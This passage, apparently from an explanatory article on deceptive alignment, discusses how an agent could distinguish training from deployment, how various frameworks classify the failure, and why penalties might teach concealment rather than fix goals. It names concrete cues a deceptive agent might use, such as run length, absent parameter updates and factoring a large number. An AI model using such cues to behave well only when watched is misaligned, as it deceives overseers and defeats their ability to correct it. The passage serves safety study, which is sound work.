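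Convincing the agent that training has ended distinguishes all three, but only if it believes the experimenter. A capable agent might look for differences between training and deployment that are hard to fake, such as having run for longer than any training episode or no longer detecting updates to its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that an agent might wait for the answer to a calculation that was too hard during training, such as factoring a very large number. Developers can't remove every such difference if they want to use the agent for new tasks.

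Different schemes classify deceptive alignment differently. Hubinger calls it an inner failure, or a failure of objective robustness if the system is not a mesa-optimiser. Under Shah's stricter definition of good feedback, it could be an outer failure, because the trainers rewarded good behaviour done for bad reasons. *Levels of goals and alignment* conjectures that it is a generalisation failure that happens entirely within training. In its example, a mouse learns to head for the top-right corner while the cheese is always there, and keeps that goal after the trainers start moving the cheese. The mouse then goes to the cheese only to get itself deployed.

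None of these labels identifies a repair, and training might change the wrong part. If the waiting agent makes a mistake and goes to B during training, an update might correct its objective, but it might instead improve its planning so that it no longer makes detectable mistakes. *Outer vs inner misalignment* similarly suggests that an AI system's beliefs may be much easier to change than its goals. A penalty for misbehaviour might then teach the system that people are likely to catch that kind of misbehaviour, without making it less willing to misbehave when it won't be caught.
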